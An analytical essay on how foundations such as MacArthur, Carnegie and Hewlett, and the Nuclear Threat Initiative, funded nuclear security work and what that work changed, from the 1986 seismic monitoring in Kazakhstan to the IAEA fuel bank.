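Von Hippel and Harold Feiveson, who had worked at the State Department on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, founded what is now Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security in 1974. Von Hippel had thought he would have to become a famous physicist before anyone listened to him on nuclear policy. Then he met Feiveson and, in his words, "saw that he was chewing on an interesting problem" (Princeton University, *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years*, 2025).

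The Princeton programme trains scientists, mainly physicists, by apprenticeship. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors work with senior staff on current policy questions, such as how to account for the plutonium a country has made. Some then go home and found similar programmes, so the Princeton group has become the centre of an international network. The group has brought Indian and Pakistani physicists together since 1998, the year both countries tested nuclear weapons. In 2006 it used a MacArthur grant to found a panel of experts on the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, which now has members from sixteen countries. MacArthur has given the programme more than $18 million since 2001, according to *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and Von Hippel, 2023).

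Princeton University claims that the programme's work with Soviet scientists contributed to the end of superpower testing and to deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. That is hard to check, since so many others were working towards the same goals. There is better evidence of the programme's influence in a smaller dispute, over President Bush's 2006 proposal for a Global Nuclear Energy Partnership to recycle nuclear fuel under international management. The Princeton group and other MacArthur grantees published a technical critique arguing that the plan could help nuclear weapons spread, and worked with advocacy groups to cut its budget. Congress reduced the proposed funding for 2007 by about a third. Reviewers working for MacArthur reported that, according to both congressional staff and advocates, the cut could not have happened without the experts. Some of those advocates were also grantees, but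 the congressional staff had less reason to favour the foundation.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, and one of its objections was that nobody could be sure the Soviets had stopped. That October, von Hippel and Velikhov spoke at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. On the bus back to the hotel, Velikhov suggested that a group outside government should come and check whether the tests had stopped.

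Von Hippel looked for a partner and found an interested seismologist at the US Geological Survey, but the administration would never have let him go. An international group of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States stopped testing too. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental organisation whose physicist, Thomas Cochran, had fought a plutonium reactor project alongside von Hippel. Cochran knew no seismologists, so the parliamentarians helped him find some. In May 1986 Cochran brought the council's chairman to Moscow, who could promise on the spot to raise the money.

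On 28 May the council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that scientists from the University of California, San Diego, had installed the first instruments in Kazakhstan by mid-July. The speed mattered because Gorbachev had not yet consulted the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, and its hardliners objected. According to a story Velikhov told von Hippel, Gorbachev said they might have to call the project off, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

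MacArthur provided major funding for the American side, as *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) acknowledged. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet partners set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to see how small a blast the stations could detect. Physics Today reported that the Soviets afterwards offered to keep the three stations and add five more, over 1,000 kilometres away. The US Air Force took over the council's monitoring programme in 1988 and paid for it from then on, according to Cochran's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

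The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments close to its test site, which few officials in Washington had expected. It did not lead to a test ban. The United States never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In *Seismology Experts*, a Los Angeles Times article, one of the seismologists said he strongly suspected the Soviets of having motives other than science. According to von Hippel, Velikhov did want the Americans there partly to help Gorbachev against opponents who wanted to start testing again.

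The project needed private money because the administration opposed its purpose. MacArthur's money may not have been essential, since the council had committed to raising whatever it needed and might have found other donors. There is a stronger case that a later experiment depended on MacArthur. In that experiment, American scientists boarded a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles to take joint measurements. John Holdren, who was on the foundation's board at the time, doubts that anyone else would have funded it.

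The contacts also had useful results that nobody had planned. Viktor Mikhailov, who ran the laboratory responsible for Soviet nuclear tests, sat in on the May 1986 meeting, and von Hippel thinks this may have made him more willing to work with American groups. In October 1991 Mikhailov came to another meeting of American and Soviet experts and spent most of it smoking in the corridor. There Thomas Neff, a physicist whom von Hippel had invited, proposed that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet warheads for use as reactor fuel. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister for atomic energy, and the sales ran from 1993 to 2013.

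### Paying for professors

By 2001 physicists of von Hippel's generation were nearing retirement, and few younger ones were taking their place. Physics departments did not regard nuclear policy analysis as physics, so people who did it struggled to get tenure, and students could see that. Two other funders, the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the John Merck Fund, left the field that year. The Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* records $16.5 million in grants since 1987, but the fund decided that a foundation of its size could do more for the environment. Benedict said that the Jones Foundation's departure made MacArthur feel "a large obligation to remain".

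In 2002 MacArthur announced a Science, Technology and Security Initiative and promised more than $50 million over six years. It said the first grants would help create ten new tenured posts for scientists and engineers and 100 shorter-term positions for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers. The universities had to authorise the new professorships and keep paying for them after the grants ended. The table shows the first university grants as the MacArthur Foundation (2003) described them.

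| University | Grant | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | $1.95 million | Two new tenured posts in the physical and biological sciences |
| Georgia Tech | $1.25 million | Help with one new faculty post |
| Cornell | $1.11 million | One new faculty post; postdoctoral and graduate research |
| Carnegie Mellon | $1.16 million | Faculty and graduate research on vulnerability to terrorism |
| Illinois | $1.35 million | Adding biological, chemical and cyber weapons to an arms control programme |
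| MIT | $2.1 million | Expanding an existing technical group |
| Stanford | $1.35 million | Expanding research on nuclear weapons and materials |
| Maryland | $1.2 million | Rethinking arms control |
| Harvard | $946,000 | Continuing six existing fellowships |

These descriptions mention only four new posts. Physics Today reported that Carnegie Mellon and Illinois were also using their grants to offer tenured posts, which makes six. The MacArthur Foundation announced that a second round of grants, about three years later, included one new tenured post at Cornell and two at Georgia Tech. The total announced is therefore between seven and nine, depending on whether the second round paid for posts that the first had already started. Some of these posts may never have been filled.

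Members of Cornell's programme recall that many recipients used MacArthur's money for positions they already had. Cornell, with its provost's support, created a new one shared between the Peace Studies Program and the department of science and technology studies. MacArthur's reviewers did not publish separate counts of new and relabelled posts. A university can save a good deal of money by relabelling an existing post, because the grant pays a salary the university would otherwise have paid. A funder can detect this only by asking what the university had planned before the grant.

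Jonathan Fanton, MacArthur's president, told grantees in 2007 that an outside review would examine whether the initiative had built a network or was "mainly supporting good work that was already underway". The reviewers were Lopez of Notre Dame and David Hart of George Mason University. Neither was a complete outsider, since Lopez received a MacArthur grant at some point and the foundation supported experts at Hart's university.

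Even so, the reviewers' findings, which the MacArthur Foundation published, were fairly blunt. The reviewers expected the initiative to reach 60 to 70 per cent of its target of 100 new professionals, most of them working on nuclear and space weapons, and thought it might have overestimated how many faculty posts it could create. They doubted that science and engineering departments would welcome young security scholars, and suggested public policy schools instead. Most grantees had a negligible effect on policy because their centres had little skill or interest in publicity. But the reviewers judged that the expert community would have been much weaker without MacArthur, because other funders had left and nobody had replaced them.

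Fanton said the initiative had supported more than 150 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but the reviewers counted only about three dozen who had received direct support. Fanton probably included people with a looser connection to the grants.

The condition that universities keep the posts was stronger than the promise Cornell had made to Ford in 1978, because a university can quietly skip an annual payment but can't easily dismiss a tenured professor. Each post is therefore fairly secure until the professor retires. After that, the university can move it to another subject. MacArthur is unlikely to object, because it moved its nuclear grants into a time-limited "big bet" in 2015 and later left the field.

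Many of the younger scientists never reached a faculty post. The students the reviewers met doubted that universities would have permanent jobs for them, and several earlier trainees had gone to think tanks and advocacy groups. The reviewers pointed out that a technical doctorate remains useful in policy circles long after its holder has stopped doing research. This was a partial success for MacArthur, because the initiative was supplying Washington with people who understood the weapons but producing fewer of the professors needed to train the next group.

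## What did nuclear grantmaking change?

The strongest claim for nuclear philanthropy concerns the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, which the US Congress passed in the last weeks of the Soviet Union in 1991. Better known as the Nunn-Lugar Act, after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, it let the Pentagon spend money on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By December 2009, the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines, by Lugar's count. Some of these would have been eliminated anyway, because arms control treaties already required Moscow to scrap many missiles. Still, few other policies for which foundations claim some credit have had such tangible results.

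Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study that Open Philanthropy published, collected the evidence on what the foundations contributed.

### From grants to a law

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, a year after David Hamburg became its president. Carnegie Corporation (2012) says the programme aimed to revive the study of international security and fill gaps in knowledge about American-Soviet relations. The MacArthur Foundation worked alongside Carnegie and made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last grant was worth $5 million over five years.

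With this money Brookings formed a consortium that included Stanford's arms control centre and the Harvard centre that Ford had endowed. John Steinbruner at Brookings, William Perry at Stanford and Ashton Carter at Harvard developed an idea they called cooperative security. They wanted the two governments to work together to make their arsenals less dangerous, and to pay for it together where necessary, whereas arms control had mostly meant bargaining over limits. Hamburg also spent years bringing scholars and politicians together, so Nunn and Lugar already knew Carter and Perry from Carnegie's meetings.

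In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, went to an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where a participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet nuclear weapons under control. With Les Aspin, his House counterpart, he proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help transporting, storing and dismantling the weapons. The White House gave little support, many members of Congress saw the package as foreign aid, and its sponsors withdrew it on 13 November.

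Six days later Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a new Harvard study of how control over Soviet nuclear weapons could fail if the country broke apart, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. On 21 November he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to provide $500 million. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly.

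### What would have happened anyway

Nunn, Lugar, Carter, Perry and one of the aides all wrote about these events, and their accounts differ only on details such as whose office they met in. They had reason to be proud of the law, and Carter and Perry had received Carnegie's money, but the Senate's reversal is on record. It is also clear that Carnegie paid for the Harvard study.

It is less clear how far the study shaped the bill. Nunn and Aspin's failed package already included help with dismantling weapons, and the aides were working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived. Soskis had not compared the study with the text of the law or established whether the Harvard team needed Carnegie's grant. The centre had an endowment, and Carter might well have written about the most urgent security problem of the year without the grant.

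Several things besides Carter's briefing had changed by the time Congress backed a similar proposal, within two weeks of the first package's failure. This weakens the comparison in accounts that treat the failed package as a scientific control. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat. The sponsors now presented the money as defence spending, and four Soviet visitors had come to Washington to ask for help. One of them, Viktor Mikhailov, the weapons official who met American experts that October, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the act.

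Some of these appeals came before the package failed, so they can't fully explain the reversal. They also had some connection to the grants, since two of the visitors, Andrei Kokoshin and Sergei Rogov, came from a Moscow institute that took part in the Carnegie-funded work on cooperative security.

Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, so a second failure would have delayed the bill until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The foundations probably contributed to the law mainly by speeding it up.

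The value of that time depends on how quickly the Pentagon used the money. In an early critique, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the programme had so far done "relatively little", and criticised projects such as housing for former Soviet officers. Nunn and Lugar had secured authority for that housing after a March 1992 trip to Russia and Ukraine, which Carnegie paid for and Hamburg joined. The number of weapons later dismantled is evidence against much of Cato's criticism. But if the programme began slowly, passing the law a few months early mattered less.

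The grants may have had more effect on who ran the programme. Perry became President Clinton's defence secretary, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme. Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, later became deputy assistant secretary for the same work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Without the grants, Clinton would probably have filled these posts with people who had not already spent years on this problem. Soskis found that his sources covered this longer-term effect least. He also had no total for Carnegie and MacArthur's spending on the field, so the cost of the result is unknown.

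### MacArthur sets a date

When Carnegie began its programme in 1983, it could not have planned for a law on the remains of the Soviet arsenal. MacArthur, by contrast, planned its big bet backwards from the goal of ending the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that make nuclear bombs possible, and eliminating existing stocks worldwide. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) counts 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million.

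In the foundation's theory of change, grantees would develop policy proposals, build relationships with officials and bring new people into the field. Officials in several countries would then understand the dangers better and support the proposals. By 2025 this would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, agreements and habits of restraint that limit nuclear weapons. With a stable regime, governments could negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Other grants aimed to influence decisions in individual countries, which MacArthur expected would make a worldwide agreement easier.

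The 2025 date allowed time for a sympathetic American president to serve one full term, if voters elected one in 2020. After Donald Trump won in 2016, MacArthur's board put more money into protecting existing treaties but did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes.

MacArthur hired the consultancy ORS Impact in late 2017 to track the strategy. The evaluators interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They had no comparison group. They checked whether several kinds of source supported the same explanation, which they described as looking for "a mosaic of truths" rather than a single hard one. Many of the people they interviewed depended on MacArthur's grants, so the unfavourable findings deserve extra weight.

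The effect of a grant was hard to isolate. For example, MacArthur had paid for fellows to work in congressional offices, and senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate during the most recent Congress. The fellows may have encouraged these bills, but senators who already cared about nuclear weapons were also more likely to want a fellow, and the evaluators could not separate the two explanations.

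### Four decisions

Gienapp and colleagues give four examples of government action to which grantees contributed.

| Subject | What officials had to decide | What grantees did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus American plutonium | Whether to finish a plant in South Carolina that would turn it into reactor fuel | Analysed the risks and proposed other ways to dispose of it | The plant closed in 2018 |
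| American submarine fuel | Whether to study replacing highly enriched uranium with a grade unsuitable for bombs | Made the technical case to Congress and the press | Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019 |
| Japanese plutonium | What to do about a large stockpile, as a 1988 agreement with the United States came up for possible renegotiation | Met officials and published proposals in both countries | Japan acknowledged in 2018 that it needed to reduce the stockpile |
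| Finnish nuclear waste | How to keep reliable records of spent fuel buried deep underground | Developed a record-keeping method with the regulator | A pilot project |

The closure of the South Carolina plant was the largest of these changes, and officials confirmed that grantees had shaped the debate. But the plant's estimated cost had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which gave Congress a strong reason to stop building it even without worries about nuclear weapons. Experts had also campaigned against the plant under several presidents, so much of the credit belongs to work done before the big bet. The victory was incomplete, because Congress soon funded plans to make plutonium bomb cores at the same site.

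The other results were early steps. The US Navy remained reluctant to change its fuel, and Japan had acknowledged that its stockpile was too large but had not yet got rid of it. Global stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, well within the 130-tonne margin of error. Plutonium stocks rose slightly, from about 505 to 520 tonnes. The evaluators found no link between MacArthur's grants and either change.

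They concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from the work so far to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement on material by 2030. Grantees had informed officials and kept countries talking, but this gave little reason to expect the later steps to follow. Meanwhile, the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and observation flights. Talks on a treaty to stop the production of weapons-usable material had stalled before formal negotiations began.

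Trump's election explains only part of this failure. Grantees mostly met mid-level officials, while presidents and ministers made the biggest decisions, and MacArthur's plan did not explain how better-informed officials would change their leaders' minds. The grants also covered so many subjects that it was sometimes hard to see how they contributed to a common result. Several grantees did not understand the strategy when they received their money.

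These findings are about MacArthur's strategy, not the whole nuclear field. The evaluators compared less than six years of the foundation's grants with its own targets. They did not assess what would have happened without university arms control centres, some of which were already forty years old when the big bet began. The field could have been well worth building even if MacArthur misses its 2030 target by a wide margin.

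### Hewlett bets on the moment

The Hewlett Foundation entered the field in 2008 because it thought the politics had become unusually favourable. In 2007, Sam Nunn, William Perry and two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, had published an article calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Then Barack Obama, who had worked on the subject as a senator, won the presidency. Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million before it left in 2014, and more than half the money went to five organisations.

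ORS Impact also evaluated Hewlett's nuclear grantmaking. Its report, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), draws on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and foundation staff. The firm asked where the money had made a difference and deliberately avoided judging the initiative a success or failure. Its main example of such a difference was New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which the US Senate approved in December 2010.

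Before Hewlett arrived, organisations in the field tended to publish reports on their own, whether or not anyone in government was considering the subject. Hewlett paid for more advocacy and for media training, and its core support gave grantees room to respond to events. One grantee used the money to employ a half-time communications officer, who recruited new organisations to the treaty campaign. The Ploughshares Fund, a grantmaker that specialises in nuclear weapons, coordinated the campaign with a Hewlett grant, though many interviewees did not know that the money was Hewlett's.

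The evaluators thought it unlikely that Hewlett's work was the only reason New START passed. The vote was 71 to 26 and a treaty needs two-thirds, so it would have failed if seven supporters had voted no. A campaign could plausibly have changed that many votes, but the evaluators did not try to identify senators it had persuaded.

Hewlett also set more than 100 policy targets over seven years, far more than its budget could support. Its staff judged that over 80 per cent of grants had met their targets, but they relied on reports from grantees, who could lose future funding by admitting failure. Hewlett kept Senate approval of a treaty banning all nuclear tests as a target even after people in the field had concluded that neither the president nor the Senate would take up the treaty. ORS Impact thought the foundation should have looked for smaller steps to prepare for a better moment.

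### A programme to keep the field going

The MacArthur Foundation ended its big bet earlier than planned, after a review in late 2020, and then spent about $30 million on a closing programme. It counts 52 grants between 2021 and 2024. By then its aims mostly concerned the field itself. The largest share, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten established organisations. Smaller sums went to bringing in new people, research questioning deterrence, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change.

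The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is based on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. It gives a "good progress" rating only to support for established organisations. The standard was modest, since all ten organisations had tried to raise money elsewhere and nearly half had found at least some. The attempt to bring in new people made "mixed progress". Grantees had 63 policies and practices to diversify the field, 33 of them new, but a few observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave when funding and working conditions were poor.

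The work on deterrence had only two years, too little for much rigorous research, and American policy was moving against it, towards a nuclear build-up. The evaluators also assessed the whole field using the James Irvine Foundation's list of features. They found a vast knowledge base, which MacArthur and other funders had helped create, but little shared identity, leaders who had been in place for decades, and no effort to build public support. Few voters would have punished a politician for ignoring the field's expertise.

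### Does the field need a political opening?

Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees could make use of a political opening, but saw no evidence that they could reliably create one or keep it from closing. The stronger claim that field-building works only when an opening arrives is easily circular, because after any success one can find something that made it possible. The evaluators' definition of favourable conditions, that decision-makers are actively considering an important policy, helps because an observer can check it before knowing the result.

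Most of the successes came when officials already had a decision to make. In November 1991, Nunn had just failed to win enough votes for a proposal on Soviet weapons and had days left to try again. In 2010, the Senate was considering New START. The US government had to decide what to do with a plutonium plant it could hardly afford. By contrast, nobody in a position to approve the test ban treaty was considering it, and years of preparation made no difference.

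But experts need more than an opening to influence policy. In 2017 and 2018, the Trump administration was considering whether to stay in the Iran deal. MacArthur's grantees had analysis ready and good contacts, but the administration left anyway. American officials also valued grantees' advice on North Korea before Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018, but grantees had no clear way to influence the talks between the two men. Experts seem to have much more influence when the decision-maker already wants roughly what they are offering, as Nunn did when he needed help persuading his colleagues.

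An opening in government isn't always necessary either. One of Hewlett's successes was a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from Carnegie Corporation, negotiated it directly with the companies. The American scientists who took seismometers to Kazakhstan in 1986 were invited by Moscow but went against their own government's wishes.

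Some work is also most useful when politics is going badly. MacArthur's grantees helped senators block new sanctions on Iran and encouraged European governments to stay in the nuclear deal after the United States left. They also kept unofficial talks going with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans, sometimes carrying messages for the US government. One grantee defended the Iran work by saying that "a slow death" of the deal was "better than a quick death". Such work is hard to value because its benefit is that things get worse more slowly.

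Some openings are easier to foresee than others. Japan's agreement with the United States had included a date for possible renegotiation since 1988, and one of MacArthur's grantees began preparing three years ahead. Congress passes a defence bill every year. But no foundation could have planned for the coup against Gorbachev, and the chance of being present for events like that depends on how long a funder stays. Suppose a subject has a one-in-ten chance of a major opening each year. A funder that stays for five years would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing none (0.9^5), and one that stays for twenty years only a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20). Carnegie had been funding nuclear work for eight years when the Soviet Union began to fall apart.

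The main resource Carnegie had ready by then was people. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* was a new study of a new problem, but its authors had worked on Soviet weapons for years and knew the senators. A former member of the Harvard team said that without those relationships, the research might never have reached the politicians. This is a reason to favor core support and long commitments over a collection of finished reports, which go out of date.

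Supporting a field during the wait is also expensive, and a funder can't easily tell in the meantime whether the field is any good. Strong and weak fields both produce papers, meetings and officials who say they found the advice helpful. Smaller decisions that come up every year offer a partial test. The money for submarine fuel research, for example, was only a few million dollars, but Congress had to approve it each year, and congressional staff could say whether the experts had influenced them.

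## What happens when one donor founds an institution?

Carnegie and MacArthur could wait years for a political opening because they had their own endowments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, started with a pledge from one donor, CNN founder Ted Turner. In 2000 Turner was alarmed by a *60 Minutes* report on how many nuclear weapons still existed, and he contacted former senator Sam Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary. Nunn and Curtis spent the second half of the year studying what a private body could usefully do. Seven experts at the Harvard centre that Ford had endowed wrote memos for them, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*.

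Turner and Nunn launched NTI on 8 January 2001 with a pledge of $250 million over five years. At $50 million a year, this was a very large sum for the field, even after inflation, given that MacArthur had awarded an average of $19 million a year in the 1980s. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) reported that Nunn still called the sum "small potatoes" compared with the dangers. He said NTI would look for niches and try to be a catalyst.

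### A pledge made in shares

Turner had pledged shares in AOL Time Warner, the media company in which he held most of his wealth. By October 2002 the shares had lost nearly 80 per cent of their value, so $250 million of stock was worth little more than $50 million. NTI had spent about $37 million in 21 months, or $21 million a year, and was short of cash, according to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative*.

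Turner ended up paying about $74 million, Caroline Preston reported in the Chronicle of Philanthropy in June 2008. That averages less than $15 million a year over the planned five years, or about $10 million a year over the seven and a half years since the launch, compared with the planned $50 million a year. Turner's other charities could not help, because they depended on the same shares. In 2003 his environmental foundation laid off half its staff and stopped making grants for a year.

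The investor Warren Buffett pledged $2.5 million in October 2002 and became an adviser to NTI. The sum would have covered less than three weeks of the planned budget, but Nunn expected Buffett's name to attract other donors. The financier Peter G. Peterson was among the donors who followed. Buffett later gave $50 million for a reserve of reactor fuel, but NTI could not spend that money on its own staff.

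The table shows averages of NTI's later income and spending, based on the tax filings in ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*. Averages are more informative than single years because, under American accounting rules, a multi-year grant generally counts as income in the year the donor promises it.

| Period | Income per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005, as pledged | $50 million | – |
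| 2011–2012 | $4.4 million | $14.4 million |
| 2013–2016 | $15.6 million | $13.4 million |
| 2017–2019 | $37.3 million | $19.6 million |
| 2020–2024 | $16.2 million | $21.9 million |

At the end of 2012 NTI's net assets were $16.7 million, little more than a year's spending. NTI then recovered, but its income over the 14 years from 2011 to 2024 totaled $264 million, about what Turner had promised over five.

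### The uranium at Vinca

The Vinca Institute, outside Belgrade, Serbia, had 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in unused reactor fuel. The US government said this was enough for two and a half bombs, though a crude design would have needed nearly all of it for one. American officials had worried about the fuel since the mid-1990s but did not want to give the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, a bargaining chip. He fell from power in October 2000. *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) reconstructs what happened next, largely from interviews with officials and NTI staff.

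The new government would not give up the fresh fuel unless somebody also dealt with the institute's spent fuel. An official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, called the spent fuel "a horror story". But the State Department's money for such work was meant for material that could be used in a weapon, and officials said the spent fuel did not qualify.

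NTI had considered removing the uranium on its own until Debra Cagan, a State Department official who had another plan, told it to stay away. In July 2001 she called back, asked for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Turner, Nunn and Curtis, who made up NTI's executive committee, discussed the request by phone. Turner asked why the government could not pay, then agreed.

Some of Cagan's colleagues did not want a private group involved in moving bomb material. When American negotiators went to Belgrade in February 2002, they had orders not to discuss NTI's money. They offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel, and two days of talks failed. Days later Laura Holgate, a former Pentagon official working for NTI, stopped in Belgrade on her way home from Moscow, promised the $5 million and got an agreement in principle.

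This comparison slightly overstates how decisive NTI's money was, since the Yugoslavs had heard about it the previous August and were holding out for it. But they had been asking for help with the spent fuel since 1999, before NTI existed, so they would probably have refused $700,000 even if they hadn't heard about NTI's money.

On 22 August 2002 a convoy took the fresh fuel to Belgrade airport, while 1,200 guards protected the route and two decoy convoys took other roads. A plane flew the fuel to Russia. The US government paid Yugoslavia and two Russian institutes a total of about $2.5 million. NTI's $5 million and about $2 million from the IAEA went towards dealing with the spent fuel. That work needed far more money, and the spent fuel stayed at Vinca until 2010.

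NTI said at the time that the US government had no authority to pay for the spent fuel. State Department officials later told Bleek that they could have found the money. They may be right, because the fund they used for the operation could legally be spent despite "any other provision of law". If so, the law was less of an obstacle than NTI believed, and NTI's money was a way around a cautious bureaucracy. The money still saved time while a few guards were protecting enough uranium for at least one bomb.

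The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen*, an opinion article published that month, argued that a government programme could deal with the most dangerous sites within a few years for perhaps $50 million a year. Turner had meant to give NTI the same amount. With its full budget, NTI could have offered to help at several more sites. It could not have run such a programme alone, because it needed governments to negotiate with Russia and guard the convoys.

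### A bank for reactor fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and a plant that makes it can also make uranium for bombs. A country that fears its foreign suppliers will cut it off has a reason to build its own plant. An international fuel reserve would weaken that reason. Governments had discussed one for decades, but nobody had set one up.

Buffett had told Nunn not to be shy about bringing him "a big idea". In September 2006 Nunn went to the IAEA in Vienna and offered $50 million of Buffett's money to start a reserve that the agency would own. In return, IAEA member states had to add $100 million, in cash or uranium, within two years, and the agency had to approve the project. Nunn had suggested that governments match the gift one to one, but Buffett insisted on two to one because he wanted them to do more than express support. He also wanted a deadline, though he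 extended it three times, by a year each, according to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017).

The United States pledged nearly $50 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million, Norway $5 million and the European Union what NTI put at $32 million. These pledges came to about $97 million, and Kuwait's pledge of $10 million in March 2009 took the total past the threshold. Governments eventually paid about $75 million and the European Union a further €22.8 million, according to NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*.

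Approval took longer. Some countries suspected that the bank was a scheme to take away their right to enrich uranium, and the IAEA had to assure them that they could use it without giving up that right. Others questioned why a private group was involved in a matter for governments. Curtis and his colleague Corey Hinderstein spent months meeting undecided delegations. The two had passes to the board meeting in December 2010 but stayed out of the room during the vote and listened over an audio link. The board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

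Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site, and the bank opened there in August 2017, eleven years after Buffett's offer. It was still empty because the IAEA had not yet bought any uranium, although Welna (2017), in *Warren Buffett Backs Nuclear Fuel Bank In Kazakhstan*, told radio listeners that it held about 90 tonnes. The fuel arrived in 2019.

Governments clearly had the money for the bank, since the United States gave almost as much as Buffett. They had lacked someone to go first, and a proposal from Washington might have made the suspicious countries more suspicious. The bank's effect on the world's safety is much harder to judge. Holgate argued that "no one loses" if nobody ever uses the fuel, since a country might skip enrichment because the bank exists. That is reasonable, but it means that a lack of customers isn't evidence of either success or failure. The Emirates have ruled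 out enrichment, but their ambassador described the gift to the bank as following from that policy. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, made the more modest claim that the bank takes away the main excuse for building an enrichment plant.

### Biology, AI and the present donors

NTI worked on biological threats early on. Its old project list includes disease-surveillance networks in the Middle East and the Mekong basin and an outbreak fund with the World Health Organization. By 2025 biology was its largest single programme, at $4.8 million of the $23.2 million it spent in total, according to NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026). The two main nuclear programmes together cost $6.8 million, and a newer one on AI and emerging technology cost about $850,000.

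Much of the biological work now also concerns AI. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, NTI had senior officials and technologists play through a scenario in which extremists used AI to engineer a pandemic virus. It then set up the AIxBio Global Forum, where AI companies, academics and officials discuss how to prevent such misuse. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among those who signed a statement from the forum in June 2025. NTI also took American experts to China for the first unofficial biosecurity talks held there in person since 2018.

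In 2025, individuals provided 47 per cent of NTI's income, foundations 31 per cent, companies 19 per cent and foreign governments 3 per cent. NTI takes no money from the US government. Its donors include the AI safety funder Coefficient Giving.

A few donors have supplied much of NTI's money. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, which compiles tax filings and may miss recent grants, lists $68.7 million in grants to NTI between 2019 and 2025. Almost a third came from the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which Buffett has largely funded and whose last recorded grant to NTI was in 2022. Another fifth came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for other donors, so the original source isn't visible.

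Several of the supporters who kept NTI going have now left or died. MacArthur has closed its nuclear programme. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* (2025) describes a two-year "final grant", made in September 2025, for the core support of NTI's nuclear work. Axios' *CNN founder and cable pioneer Ted Turner dies at 87* (2026) reported that Turner died in May 2026. Buffett has also died, and NTI published a tribute to him on 1 December 2026.

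Turner was still worth $2.5 billion in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). When Preston asked him in 2008 which charities were in his will, he said she would have to wait until he was gone. NTI's tribute after his death does not mention a bequest. NTI has started a Visionary Fund for its 25th anniversary to collect gifts and bequests that it can spend flexibly. It also had net assets of $76.4 million at the end of 2024, about three years' spending, though donors have probably tied some of that to particular projects.

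### Speed and exposure

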